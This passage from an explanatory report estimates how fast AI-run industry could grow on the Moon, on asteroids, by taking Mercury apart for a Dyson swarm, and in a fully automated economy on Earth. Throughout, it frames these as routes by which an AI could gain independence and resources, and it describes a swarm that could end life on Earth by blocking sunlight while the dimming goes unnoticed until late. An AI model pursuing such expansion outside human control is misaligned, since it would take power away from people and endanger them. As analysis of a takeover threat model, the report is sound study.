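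SpaceX's plan illustrates the supply claim but doesn't prove it, because SpaceX has commercial reasons to ship chips from Earth, where the best ones are already made and improve every year. An AI that cared more about independence could accept much worse chips. If chips made on the Moon used ten times as much power for the same work, the industry would need ten times as many satellites to match the imported chips. That takes only 3.3 more doublings, or a little over three years if the industry doubles every year. Making older designs doesn't require ASML's most advanced machine, but it does require very pure silicon and hundreds of precise steps, which no one has tried to carry out with lunar materials.

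## Mining asteroids with machines sent from Earth

In the question, Soares supposes that an AI would look for resources among the asteroids. An industry there could export its products without lifting them out of a gravity well, and many asteroids contain water and carbon, which are scarce in most lunar soil. But a spacecraft takes months or years to reach an asteroid, which delays deliveries from Earth and slows an industry's spread from one asteroid to the next.

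### What asteroids offer

Most asteroids orbit the Sun in the main belt, between Mars and Jupiter. The belt's total mass is about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, which is about 3% of the Moon's mass and roughly a tenth of the mass of the Earth's crust. An AI that simply wanted a lot of rock could therefore find more of it on Earth, where its first factories would be.

Asteroid material is much easier to get at than most of Earth's crust, which lies under kilometres of other rock. Machines could take a small asteroid apart completely. The escape velocity of Bennu, an asteroid 480 metres across, is about 20 centimetres per second, so a gentle push is enough to send a load into space.

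Near-Earth asteroids, whose orbits bring them close to Earth's, are easier to reach than those in the main belt, but most are small. Bennu, for example, weighs 73 million tonnes, about as much as the raw material the world economy extracts in six hours. Jensen (2023), in *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations*, counts almost a thousand near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across.

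According to Jensen, more than three quarters of all asteroids are carbonaceous, and these have the most water. Fewer than 17% are stony, with more grains of pure metal, and the remaining 8% or so are mostly metal. Water is less common among near-Earth asteroids than these shares suggest. *Asteroid mining with small spacecraft and its economic feasibility* (Calla, Fries and Welch, 2018) assumes that about 10% of near-Earth asteroids carry water, and that water makes up about 8.5% of the mass of those that do.

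Low gravity makes digging harder. Calla and colleagues propose a mining spacecraft that weighs 448 kilograms on Earth. On the asteroid Bennu, it would press on the ground about as hard as a four-gram coin does on Earth, while its drill would push it upward with a force equal to the weight of ten kilograms. Hooked grippers are supposed to hold it down, but they need solid rock. When NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft touched Bennu in 2020, its arm sank about half a metre into loose rubble.

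### What spacecraft have brought back

OSIRIS-REx returned to Earth in September 2023, seven years after launch, with 121.6 grams of the asteroid Bennu. *Robotic Asteroid Mining* (Tolley 2017) puts the mission's cost at about $800 million without the rocket, which works out to $6.6 million per gram. Japan's Hayabusa2 took six years to bring back 5.4 grams from the asteroid Ryugu and cost about 29 billion yen, then roughly $270 million. Bulk mining should cost far less per gram, because both missions paid for scientific instruments and for keeping the samples clean. But neither tested a method that a miner could use. OSIRIS-REx stirred up its sample with bottled nitrogen, which limited how often it could repeat the process.

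No private company has yet reached an asteroid. Other businesses absorbed two early asteroid-mining companies, Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries, around the end of 2018. AstroForge, a Californian startup that wants to mine platinum and similar metals, launched a 120-kilogram spacecraft called Odin on 26 February 2025. According to The Space Review, about 300 days after launch Odin was to fly past 2022 OB5, an asteroid about 100 metres across that may be metallic.

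AstroForge lost contact with its Odin spacecraft after about a day. Snowden's *Odin't*, the company's account of the mission, gives a solar panel that failed to open fully as the leading theory, and also describes faults at nearly every ground station. The company had built Odin in less than ten months for about $3.5 million and gave it a 30% chance of success. Losing a craft that cheap is affordable, but Odin carried no mining equipment and would only have flown past the asteroid.

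Aerospace America reported in June 2026 that AstroForge had assembled a successor, the 200-kilogram DeepSpace-2, for about $10 million. It will try to photograph an asteroid and perhaps land on it. It was due to launch in 2026 with a lunar lander, but NASA's *Moon Base* page now lists that flight for early 2027. The company also plans a 2027 mission that will receive no commands from the ground after leaving its rocket (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). AstroForge's chief executive told Payload that mining missions could follow before the end of the decade.

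The main belt will take longer. Kuthunur (2026) reports in *UAE unveils lander for bold 7-asteroid mission set to launch in 2028* that the United Arab Emirates will launch a spacecraft in March 2028, which should reach its last asteroid in 2034 and attempt to land there.

### Bringing back water

Calla and colleagues' spacecraft would heat the ground with microwaves, catch the steam in a cold trap and split some of the water into hydrogen and oxygen for its engine. On each trip it would extract 250 kilograms of water, use 150 as propellant and deliver 100 to a station near Earth or the Moon. It would need four and a half trips to deliver its own launch mass in water.

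The schedule allows 30 days for extraction, with sunlight half the time. This assumes that extracting a gram of water takes 2 watt-hours, the best result in experiments with imitation soil. Other experiments needed 7 and 17 watt-hours per gram, which would lengthen extraction from 30 days to 105 or 255.

A fleet of 200 would cost about $7 billion and break even after roughly ten years if customers near the Moon paid $35,000 per kilogram for water, the assumed cost of sending it from Earth. Cheaper rockets would lower that price, and at a tenth of it the fleet would earn $70 million a year and take a century to pay for itself. This is a problem for a company, but an AI that wanted the water for itself would only compare the effort of mining it with the effort of launching it from Earth.

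The fleet makes its own propellant and nothing else, so it can grow only as fast as factories on Earth build more spacecraft.

### Why a cheap journey can be slow

Calla and colleagues calculate that the craft needs a delta-v of only 437 metres per second each way for an asteroid 3% farther from the Sun than Earth is. This figure covers only the change from one orbit around the Sun to the other. Leaving low Earth orbit takes about another 3.2 km/s.

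The journey is long because the spacecraft coasts most of the way. The path that uses the least fuel follows half an ellipse around the Sun and takes 187 days. The paper allows 160 days for each journey, a figure from a study of a different asteroid, so that two journeys and the mining fit into a year. At 187 days each, the two journeys alone would take more than a year.

The asteroid also has to be in the right place when the spacecraft arrives. Earth and an asteroid return to the same relative position after a time

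S = 1 / |1/P₁ − 1/P₂|

where P₁ and P₂ are the times they take to go around the Sun. If the two orbits are nearly the same size, the periods are nearly equal, and one body needs many years to gain a lap on the other. The asteroids that take the least delta-v can therefore have the rarest launch opportunities. The table treats all orbits as circles in the same plane.

| Destination | Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Cheapest one-way trip | Time between opportunities |
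|---|---|---|---|
| Calla and colleagues' example | 1.03 | 6 months | 23 years |
| Bennu | 1.13 | 7 months | 6 years |
| Ryugu | 1.19 | 7 months | 4.4 years |
| Ceres, in the main belt | 2.77 | 16 months | 15 months |

Real orbits are tilted and stretched, which changes the best dates for a trip and often lengthens it. OSIRIS-REx took 27 months to reach Bennu, and Hayabusa2 took three and a half years to reach Ryugu.

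A miner can avoid some of the waiting by choosing an asteroid for which the timing is good. AstroForge will choose a target for DeepSpace-2 from about 28 candidates close to launch. Another company, ExLabs, has timed its mission to the asteroid Apophis to coincide with its close pass of Earth in April 2029, Space Daily reports. But a factory can't switch asteroids whenever it needs a delivery. Suppose a 100-tonne factory on Bennu doubled in mass every year, imported 5% of its equipment and could receive a shipment only every six years. The first shipment would have to contain 315 tonnes of parts, about three times the factory's starting mass.

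Spacecraft can leave at other times if they use more propellant, and an industry with plenty of water could supply the extra. Even so, Hein, Matheson and Fries (2018) conclude in *A Techno-Economic Analysis of Asteroid Mining* that how often missions fly is one of the main factors in whether asteroid mining is profitable, along with the number of spacecraft per mission and how fast they process material.

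### Growth with two years between asteroids

Travel time matters even more to an industry that copies itself. Imagine a factory that needs one year to build a copy, on asteroids so small that each has room for only one factory. Every copy has to travel for two years before it can start work. The number of working factories in year t is then

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 3)

because the factories that start work in year t are the copies begun three years earlier. In the long run, the number grows each year by a factor x that satisfies x³ = x² + 1, which gives x ≈ 1.47. The industry grows 47% a year instead of 100%, and its doubling time rises from one year to 1.8.

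| Years | Factories if all can stay on one asteroid | Factories at work if every copy must move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 28 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 189 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,278 |

If the original factory also had to move after every doubling, the industry would double only once every three years, growing 26% a year.

Larger asteroids postpone the problem. A 100-tonne seed on Bennu could double 16 times before it had turned about a tenth of the asteroid into equipment. On Atira, which is almost five kilometres across, it could double 25 times, and on Ceres about 50 times. Until then, travel would hardly slow the industry. But once a tenth of Bennu was in use, the next doubling would take another tenth, and the one after that a fifth. An industry that started on a small asteroid would therefore have to keep moving to new ones once it had grown large.

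### Jensen's plan for a single launch

Tolley describes the company SpaceFab's plan to start such an industry with one-tonne spacecraft. The spacecraft would collect iron and nickel with magnets, melt the metal and make many of their own heavy tools, while computer chips would come from Earth. SpaceFab gave no doubling time.

Jensen, a retired aerospace engineer, has worked out a more detailed plan. One rocket would carry a base station, four robots called spiders, and enough electronics, motors and solar cells for about 3,000 more spiders. The robots would turn the asteroid Atira into the frame of a rotating space station almost five kilometres wide. In Jensen's simulation, the work takes 12 years.

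The seed has to fit on one rocket. SpaceX's Falcon Heavy can send about 17 tonnes towards Mars, so even if the parts took up the entire load, there would be less than six kilograms of them per spider. Atira is also hard to reach because its orbit is tilted about 26 degrees from Earth's. Turning a spacecraft's path that far with engines alone would require a velocity change of more than 10 km/s, which is more than it takes to reach orbit from the ground. Gravity assists from planets could reduce this, but they would add years to the trip.

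One spider needs 120 hours to build another, so in principle their number could double every five days. In the simulation, some of them have to dig, so their number doubles every nine days and the first 100 take about six weeks. Growth then stops being exponential because the base station can melt enough rock for only seven building tiles an hour. Each new spider needs 13 tiles, so the spiders can build only about one more every two hours. At seven tiles an hour, making the tiles for the whole station would take four million years.

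The spiders therefore build crushers, trucks and more tile-making machines, about 23,500 pieces of equipment in all. These run on springs and heat engines, and gears and cams control them. A mechanical controller works with impure metal and millimetre tolerances, so Jensen avoids the problems of a lunar chip plant. However, the machines can only repeat simple tasks, so the spiders must do all the difficult work.

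Between 95% and 99% of the equipment would come from the asteroid, and the rest from Earth. Once the imported parts ran out, the spiders could not make more spiders. Doubling their number ten more times, to three million, would take about a thousand more rocket loads, or 17,000 tonnes of parts. Earth's electronics industry could make these without much difficulty, but sending them would require putting about 65,000 tonnes in low Earth orbit, as much as SpaceX would launch in 28 years at its recent rate. Earth would therefore need many more rockets but few new factories, as it would for NASA's lunar factory.

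Jensen's plan also assumes that the robots need almost no help from people. Radio signals take 14 to 31 minutes to reach Ceres, so operators on Earth couldn't guide the robots' movements as they could on the Moon. Capable AI could guide them instead, but it would have to run on chips at the asteroid.

### Weak sunlight and unsorted ore

Ceres and the other large asteroids are in the main belt, where a square metre receives about a seventh of the sunlight it would near Earth. NASA's 1980 design for a 100-tonne lunar factory included 22 tonnes of solar canopy. In the belt, the canopy would have to weigh about 160 tonnes, which would raise the total to 238 tonnes. If the factory still made 100 tonnes of equipment a year, it would need 2.4 years to copy itself, compared with two years on the Moon. At Bennu, where sunlight is constant and much stronger than in the belt, it would need just over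 one year.

A small asteroid could not hold all the solar panels. Bennu catches enough sunlight for only about a dozen such factories, so after three or four doublings the industry would have to put new panels in space beside it. Thin mirrors that concentrate sunlight could save mass, as could nuclear reactors, at least while Earth supplied the fuel.

Asteroids also lack most of the rich ores found on Earth, where hot water has dissolved metals out of large volumes of rock and left them in veins. By the NASA team's formula, a factory making machines that were 1% copper would process about two kilograms of typical copper ore on Earth for each kilogram of machinery, compared with about 80 kilograms of carbonaceous asteroid or 750 of lunar soil. Iron and nickel are exceptions, because some large asteroids melted early in their history and the metal sank to the centre, taking most of the platinum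 with it. Later collisions broke some of these asteroids open, and many metallic asteroids are probably pieces of their cores.

A seed of machines would get more sunlight and start faster on a near-Earth asteroid than in the asteroid belt, but the belt would give it far more room to grow. Metzger's plan sends machines to Ceres only once the lunar industry can make its own chips, and by then the long journey from Earth would matter much less.

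## Taking Mercury apart to build solar collectors

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) is the best-known calculation of how a small start in space could lead to machines catching nearly all the Sun's light. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that automated machines could take all of Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn half of it into solar collectors. Mercury weighs almost 140 times as much as the whole asteroid belt, and a square metre there receives 6.6 times as much sunlight as one near Earth.

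Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that intelligent life seems likely to have arisen elsewhere, yet nobody has seen any sign of it. They argued that a civilisation could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach, which makes the lack of any sign more puzzling. Launching the probes would take up to six hours' worth of the Sun's energy, so they had to show how a civilisation could collect that much.

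Their answer was a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit the Sun and together catch much of its light. Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* traces the idea to a 1960 paper by the physicist Freeman Dyson. Each collector could follow its own orbit and beam its power elsewhere with lasers or microwaves. A rigid shell around the Sun would be unstable and mechanically impossible, as *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) explains.

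Armstrong and Sandberg chose Mercury because planets are the largest source of material and the easiest design would place the collectors about as far from the Sun as the planet they came from. Mercury is also about 70% metal. Half of its mass spread over a sphere the size of its orbit would come to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. They consider this ample, since a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of struts would probably be enough.

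### The growth loop

The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. In full sunlight the panels receive 9 gigawatts, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of this, 3 gigawatts, becomes useful power. They allot a tenth of that power to launching material, probably with mass drivers. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and processing material, or is lost.

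Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so 0.3 gigawatts can launch 33 kilograms a second, or about a million tonnes a year. Half of this is suitable for collectors, enough for 134 square kilometres of them. After five years of processing and transport, the collectors are in orbit, beaming power back to Mercury to launch more material.

In five years, one square kilometre of collectors can therefore launch the material for another 673 square kilometres. For simplicity, the table assumes that everything launched during a five-year cycle starts working at the end of it. Half of Mercury is exactly enough to surround the Sun, so the last column gives both the share of sunlight caught and the share of the planet used.

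| Year | Collectors at work (km²) | Share of sunlight caught, and of Mercury used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 5 | 670 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10 | 450,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 15 | 310 million | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 20 | 210 billion | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 25 | 140 trillion | 0.3% |
| 31 | 42,000 trillion | 100% |

Surrounding the Sun takes 55 doublings of the collector area, starting from one square kilometre. After 47 doublings, in year 25, 99.7% of Mercury is still in place.

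The last stage of the disassembly is quick because the swarm is by then so powerful. Mercury's gravitational binding energy, the energy needed to pull the planet apart against its gravity, is about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives off that much in 79 minutes. The swarm collects 0.3% of the sunlight, converts a third of it to power and uses a tenth of that power for lifting, so the machines need about 16 months to launch the rest of the planet. They launch 7.6 trillion tonnes a second, about 70 times as much as the world economy extracts in a year. Processing the last of the material takes another five years.

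In Armstrong and Sandberg's own simulation, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four. In the simplified version, it takes 26 years. If every load instead takes the full five years to become working collectors, the collecting area doubles about every eight and a half months, dismantling Mercury takes 35 years, and the swarm is complete after 40.

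As they point out, most of the details matter little. Halving the efficiency of the collectors adds only three and a half years. The five-year delay has a much larger effect, although it is little more than a guess. Cutting it to six months would shorten the whole project to about five years, and doubling it would lengthen the project to more than fifty.

### What the first square kilometre needs from Earth

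The 31-year estimate assumes that the first panels have already been built on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg do not estimate the mass of the mines, mass drivers and factories also needed at the start, which would probably weigh far more than the panels. This equipment would have to produce about 530,000 tonnes of collectors a year. The lunar factory NASA proposed in 1980 would make its own mass in machinery in one working year. At that rate, the starting equipment on Mercury would weigh about half a million tonnes.

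Collectors are simpler than factories, so the true figure could be much lower. In *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, Shubov (2021) estimates that most industrial machines can produce their own mass in a few days. Shubov also expects a first colony to become a Dyson swarm after about 50 doublings, with 10¹⁹ tonnes of structures and machinery and 3 × 10²⁴ watts of electric power. Halving those figures 50 times gives a starting industry of about 8,900 tonnes and 2.7 gigawatts, close to the 3 gigawatts that Armstrong and Sandberg start with.

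Earth would not have to send all of this. A seed of 100 tonnes could grow to 8,900 tonnes in six or seven doublings, or to half a million tonnes in about twelve. At one doubling a year, the 31-year period would start roughly six to twelve years after the seed landed.

Landing a seed on Mercury is much harder than landing one on the Moon. A spacecraft falling towards the Sun picks up speed, which it has to lose on arrival, and Mercury has no atmosphere to slow it down. Going directly from low Earth orbit to the surface takes a total change in velocity of about 16 km/s. With the exhaust velocity of SpaceX's Raptor engine, each kilogram landed requires 74 kilograms in low Earth orbit, compared with 4.9 for the Moon.

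The European and Japanese spacecraft BepiColombo took a slower route that saves propellant, and entered orbit around Mercury on 21 November 2026 after an eight-year journey, according to ESA's *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge*. Emily B (2026) reports in *BepiColumbo Orbits Mercury Despite Curtailed Insertion Burn* that it needed nine flybys of Earth, Venus and Mercury, and is the second spacecraft to orbit the planet. No spacecraft has made a soft landing there.

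Even by the direct route, sending 100 tonnes of machinery to Mercury, with another 100 tonnes of tanks and engines, would mean launching about 15,000 tonnes into low Earth orbit. At its recent rate, SpaceX would take six and a half years to launch that much. At today's price, the launches would cost $53 billion, about as much as launching a one-gigawatt orbital data centre. Existing industry on Earth could therefore supply the seed if someone worked out how to build it.

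### No room for imports

Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation includes no imports from Earth, and the plan would not work if it needed many. The finished collectors weigh 1.65 × 10²⁰ tonnes. If Earth had to supply even a billionth of that, it would have to send 165 billion tonnes, about as much raw material as the world economy extracts in a year and a half, and nearly all of it in the last few years of construction. At its recent launch rate, SpaceX could deliver about 16 tonnes a year to Mercury by the direct route if it launched nothing else.

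The industry on Mercury therefore has to make everything it needs, including chips, while it is still tiny compared with the finished swarm. Otherwise, deliveries from Earth would eventually limit its growth, and expanding Earth's industry would only delay this.

The need for people would also limit growth. Shubov proposes a "guided" factory that gets its most complicated machinery from Earth and has a crew of astronauts that grows with the factory. After fifty doublings, a crew of ten would number about 10¹⁶, as many people as Shubov estimates will eventually live in the solar system. Only a factory that ran itself could grow as fast as Armstrong and Sandberg suppose.

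They defend full automation by assuming that people can eventually do anything nature does and that any task that can be performed can be automated. Living things copy themselves from raw materials, so self-copying machines are possible in principle. But the paper predicts such machines and AI within "the next few millennia", and the 31 years begin only once both exist. Shubov thinks a self-replicating factory may need technology from later centuries.

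The calculation is an example of exploratory engineering, the study of machines that known physics allows but nobody can yet build. Such work is better at showing that a machine is possible than at estimating when it could be built. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls the calculation a striking example, but says that almost nobody has combined exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI to estimate how long a Dyson swarm would take to develop.

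The first collectors also have to be made from Mercury's surface, which contains much less iron than its core. By Shubov's figures, the soil is 0.6–1.7% iron, 5–10% aluminium and 8–17% magnesium. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that the early collectors may need to contain less iron. If the machines could only ever use the aluminium, about 7% of what they dug up instead of half, growth would take 42 years instead of 29 by the simplified calculation. That delay is modest for such a large change, and using magnesium as well would shorten it.

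### The heat problem

A more serious objection is that Mercury would overheat. Towards the end, the swarm beams enormous power to the planet, and most of it turns into heat there. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, by the blogger thequantummilkman, uses the Stefan–Boltzmann law to calculate that if the swarm sent the Sun's entire output, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate the energy away. The most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000 kelvin, and most of the rock and metal in Mercury melts at around 2,000.

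The temperature the machines can survive therefore limits the power they can use. The table shows how long it would take to lift the whole planet at that limit, first if half the power went into lifting, as thequantummilkman assumes, and then if a tenth did, as in the original paper.

| Surface temperature (kelvin) | Heat radiated (watts) | Years if half the power lifts material | Years if a tenth does |
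|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 13,000 | 120,000 |
| 2,000 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 840 | 7,600 |
| 3,000 | 3 × 10²⁰ | 170 | 1,500 |
| 4,000 | 1 × 10²¹ | 53 | 470 |

These times would be about two-thirds longer because the planet's surface shrinks as the machines remove it. On the other hand, factories in orbit could do much of the processing and release their heat there. Growth would be exponential for about the first two decades and then level off.

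The objection is convincing against dismantling all of Mercury in 31 years, but much weaker against building the swarm. If collectors weighed 39 grams per square metre, 1% of Mercury would be enough. That weight is a hundredth of the paper's figure, but still five times that of the thin film alone. At 2,000 kelvin, launching 1% of Mercury would take 14 years if half the power went into lifting, or about 125 years if a tenth did. As thequantummilkman also suggests, the machines could move on to the asteroids once Mercury was as hot as they could tolerate. The asteroids are spread out and have little gravity, and by then the swarm could beam power to them. The belt weighs 0.7% as much as Mercury, so at 39 grams per square metre, half of it would cover almost three-quarters of the sphere.

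### When Earth would go dark

These machines could end life on Earth without touching it, by blocking its sunlight. The swarm would orbit between the Sun and the Earth, and if the collectors were evenly spread, whatever share of the Sun's light they caught, Earth would lose the same share of its sunlight.

For most of the project, nobody on Earth would notice the dimming. If the collecting area doubled every eight and a half months until the swarm was complete, the loss of sunlight would reach 0.1% about seven years before the end, as much as the Sun's brightness varies over its eleven-year cycle. It would reach 1% less than five years before the end and 10% a little over two years before. Half of the sunlight would disappear in the last eight and a half months. People might detect the machines on Mercury much earlier, but by the time the loss of light affected harvests, the swarm would be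 capturing more than a trillion times the power it started with.

If heat limited the launches, the dimming would be much slower. At 2,000 kelvin, with the lighter collectors and a tenth of the power used for lifting, Earth would lose about 0.8% of its original sunlight each year.

How dark it finally became would depend on the collectors' orbits. If they orbited at random, some would shade others, and the share of light they blocked would be

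1 − e^(−τ)

where τ is their total area divided by the area of the sphere. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) gives this formula as a rough bound for a swarm that avoids collisions but not shadows. With collectors equal in area to the whole sphere, τ is 1 and the swarm blocks 63% of the light. The remaining 37% would still let many plants grow. Blocking 99% would take 4.6 times as much collecting area, which light collectors would make fairly easy.

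Whether Earth would also freeze depends on where the swarm sent its waste heat. Almost all the energy it collected would eventually become heat. If the swarm radiated this heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy as it does now, but as infrared. A collector at Mercury's distance that radiated from its outer side would reach about 360 °C, too cool to glow visibly. Earth could then stay fairly warm, but plants cannot live on infrared, so almost everything that depends on them would die. If the swarm directed its heat away from Earth, losing 10% of the sunlight would cool the planet by 6 or 7 °C before any feedbacks, about as much as in the last ice age.

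An AI could prevent this by leaving a gap in the swarm. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts Earth's share of the sky as seen from the Sun at about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same share of the Sun's light, about 170,000 terawatts, strikes Earth, so the swarm would have to give up at least that much to spare it.

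A simple hole in the swarm would let more sunlight through, because the Sun is much wider than the Earth. For everyone on the daylight side to see the whole Sun, the hole would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across at Mercury's distance. It would let through 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's light, about 30,000 times as much as reaches Earth, but collectors farther out could catch nearly all of the excess.

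The hole would also have to follow the Earth. A collector at Mercury's distance orbits the Sun every 88 days, so different collectors would keep passing between the Earth and the Sun. Each could turn its edge to the Sun as it crossed the hole, so that it cast almost no shadow. A permanently empty ring in line with the Earth's orbit would make this unnecessary, but would lose about 0.7% of the sunlight unless collectors farther out caught it. Turning the collectors would lose far less, but the AI would have to keep doing it, and clear away broken collectors, for as long as it wanted the Earth to have daylight.

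## A fully automated economy on Earth

The plans for the Moon, the asteroids and Mercury all begin with a small seed of machinery that must become able to make its own parts. An AI on Earth could begin with an industry that already makes everything it uses, from mining trucks to chips. But that industry needs people to run it, and the number of people grows slowly. If AI and robots could do all their work, the industry's growth would depend on how quickly machines can make more machines.

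### How fast an economy can copy itself

The best evidence comes from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. In the United States, the Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns their answers into tables. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns. Von Neumann, whose work on self-copying machines inspired NASA's lunar factory, also showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

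A simple example is an economy with only workshops and power stations, both built from the same kind of machine, which never wears out. Each machine in a workshop makes two new machines a year, and making one takes one unit of energy. Every three machines in a power station supply two units of energy a year.

Suppose this economy has 100 machines, 25 in workshops and 75 in power stations. The workshops can make 50 machines a year, using all 50 units of energy that the power stations supply. The economy ends the year with 150 machines. If it divides the new ones in the same proportions, it can grow 50% every year and double in 1.7 years. No other division gives faster growth in the long run.

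An economy with 50 machines in workshops and 50 in power stations has too many workshops. Its power stations supply only 33 units of energy, so it makes only 33 machines in the first year. If it puts all its new machines into power stations, it grows 33% in the first year, 42% in the second and 49% in the third.

Power is the main limit on this economy's growth. Workshops that made machines twice as fast would raise the maximum growth rate from 50% to 57% a year, but power stations that needed half as many machines would raise it to 80%.

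The calculation for a real economy works the same way, with hundreds of industries:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x is the list of what each industry produces in a year. Ax is the output that industries use up as materials and services, Dx is the output that replaces worn-out equipment, and gKx is the new equipment needed for every industry to grow at rate g. Von Neumann's maximum is the highest g for which some mix of industries can satisfy the equation.

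### Doubling about once a year

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) applies this method to the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries. Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do all human work, using robots for physical tasks, and that no other technology improves. Physical output could then double roughly every year. Tables for other rich countries give similar results.

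Today's economy grows much more slowly than a fully automated one could because human labour eventually limits what extra machines can produce, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An economy that could build its own workers could put nearly all its output into growth.

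The cost of robots hardly affects how fast the economy grows. Binder expects a mass-produced humanoid robot to cost about as much as a car. If it cost $30,000 and replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock, it would pay for itself in six weeks. The economy can't double that fast, because each new robot also needs mines, steel mills and power stations to work in. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, growth would slow only slightly.

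Other assumptions affect the doubling time more. Allowing for the time it takes to build factories lengthens it, but it stays well under two years. The doubling time would be closer to two years if the economy replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

These figures measure physical output rather than GDP, because the prices that GDP depends on would change drastically. They also apply to an economy that makes mostly machinery, metals, energy and buildings, so this growth wouldn't depend on whether AI could replace doctors or babysitters.

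Binder thinks the true rate would be higher, because today's factories were designed around expensive human workers. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster*, he estimates that existing or historical methods, chosen for speed, could double output in four to eight months. The economy would spend less on offices and use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If output doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold over a machine's 30-year life, so durability would be worth little. Some old methods would also become attractive again, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne of steel.

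Construction time limits how much any of this can help. In a simplified economy with a single industry, Binder's formula is

g = r × e^(−gτ)

where r is the growth rate without delays and τ is the time between making equipment and putting it to use. Suppose τ is half a year. An economy that would otherwise double every year then doubles every 16 months. If its machines became ten times as productive, it would double every five weeks without the delay, but every three and a half to four months with it.

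### The slow first years

The American economy is far from the mix of industries that grows fastest, because it makes many consumer goods and services but relatively few machine tools. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics*, Binder models a shift to that mix that keeps people's consumption at least at today's level. In this model, machinery and metal production could double within months. Electricity would take much longer because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment to expand.

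| Assumptions | Years until energy output doubles | Until it quadruples | Until it is eight times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment runs for today's hours, no construction delay | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Equipment runs around the clock, no construction delay | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Around the clock, half-year delay, half of output reinvested | 4.3 | 6.6 | – |

The first doubling would therefore take about four years and the second about two. Tearing down shops and offices to reuse their materials would save a few months at most, because most existing buildings and equipment either serve people's needs or, like houses, are useless for making machines.

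Starting with a small part of the economy causes a surprisingly short delay. In a simpler version of the model, investors put 13% of the country's output each year into a fully automated sector, and total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, doubling takes about twelve years. An AI that controlled a thousandth of the economy would thus be about seven years behind one that could direct all of the economy's investment in physical equipment.

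### From human hands to robot factories

In *The industrial explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought reach a similar doubling time by much rougher methods. They divide the growth into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps through cameras and headsets. They estimate that this could make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that office workers moving to manual jobs could double the physical workforce. Together, these changes would raise output about tenfold. This gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

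In the second stage, robots replace human workers and build more robots. One estimate of their doubling time divides the value of factories by the value they produce each year. American manufacturing had $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value (the essay prints billions), so it would take about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could make factories two to four times as productive, which would cut this to a year or less.

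The other estimate starts from wages. A robot that works day and night and matches the best workers might do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But the robots would also have to build new factories, and building them in weeks instead of years would be very expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years. They then shorten it to about one year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price. They call all this tentative, and their appendix ends with a longer estimate for the real world, "on the order of a few years".

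The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things almost atom by atom. Small things can reproduce quickly. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

They expect growth to speed up on the way there as robots become cheaper to make. In the economy as a whole, costs halve with about every three doublings of production. If robots started with a one-year doubling time and followed the same pattern, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. The total would never exceed six years, however many doublings there were. After 30 doublings, the doubling time would be under nine hours. With the most favourable learning curve they consider, it would be less than a second, which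 shows that such extrapolation is a poor guide to the final speed.

Energy sets a firmer limit. A reader of *The industrial explosion* objected that a solar-powered factory can't double until its panels have collected enough energy to make another set, which takes today's panels about a year. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, Binder finds that energy is the tightest bottleneck with current technology. In an all-electric, solar-powered economy, the power industry needs about 19 months to produce enough to replace its own equipment, counting everything its suppliers use. Machine-tool factories need about a month, and steel mills need less than three weeks.

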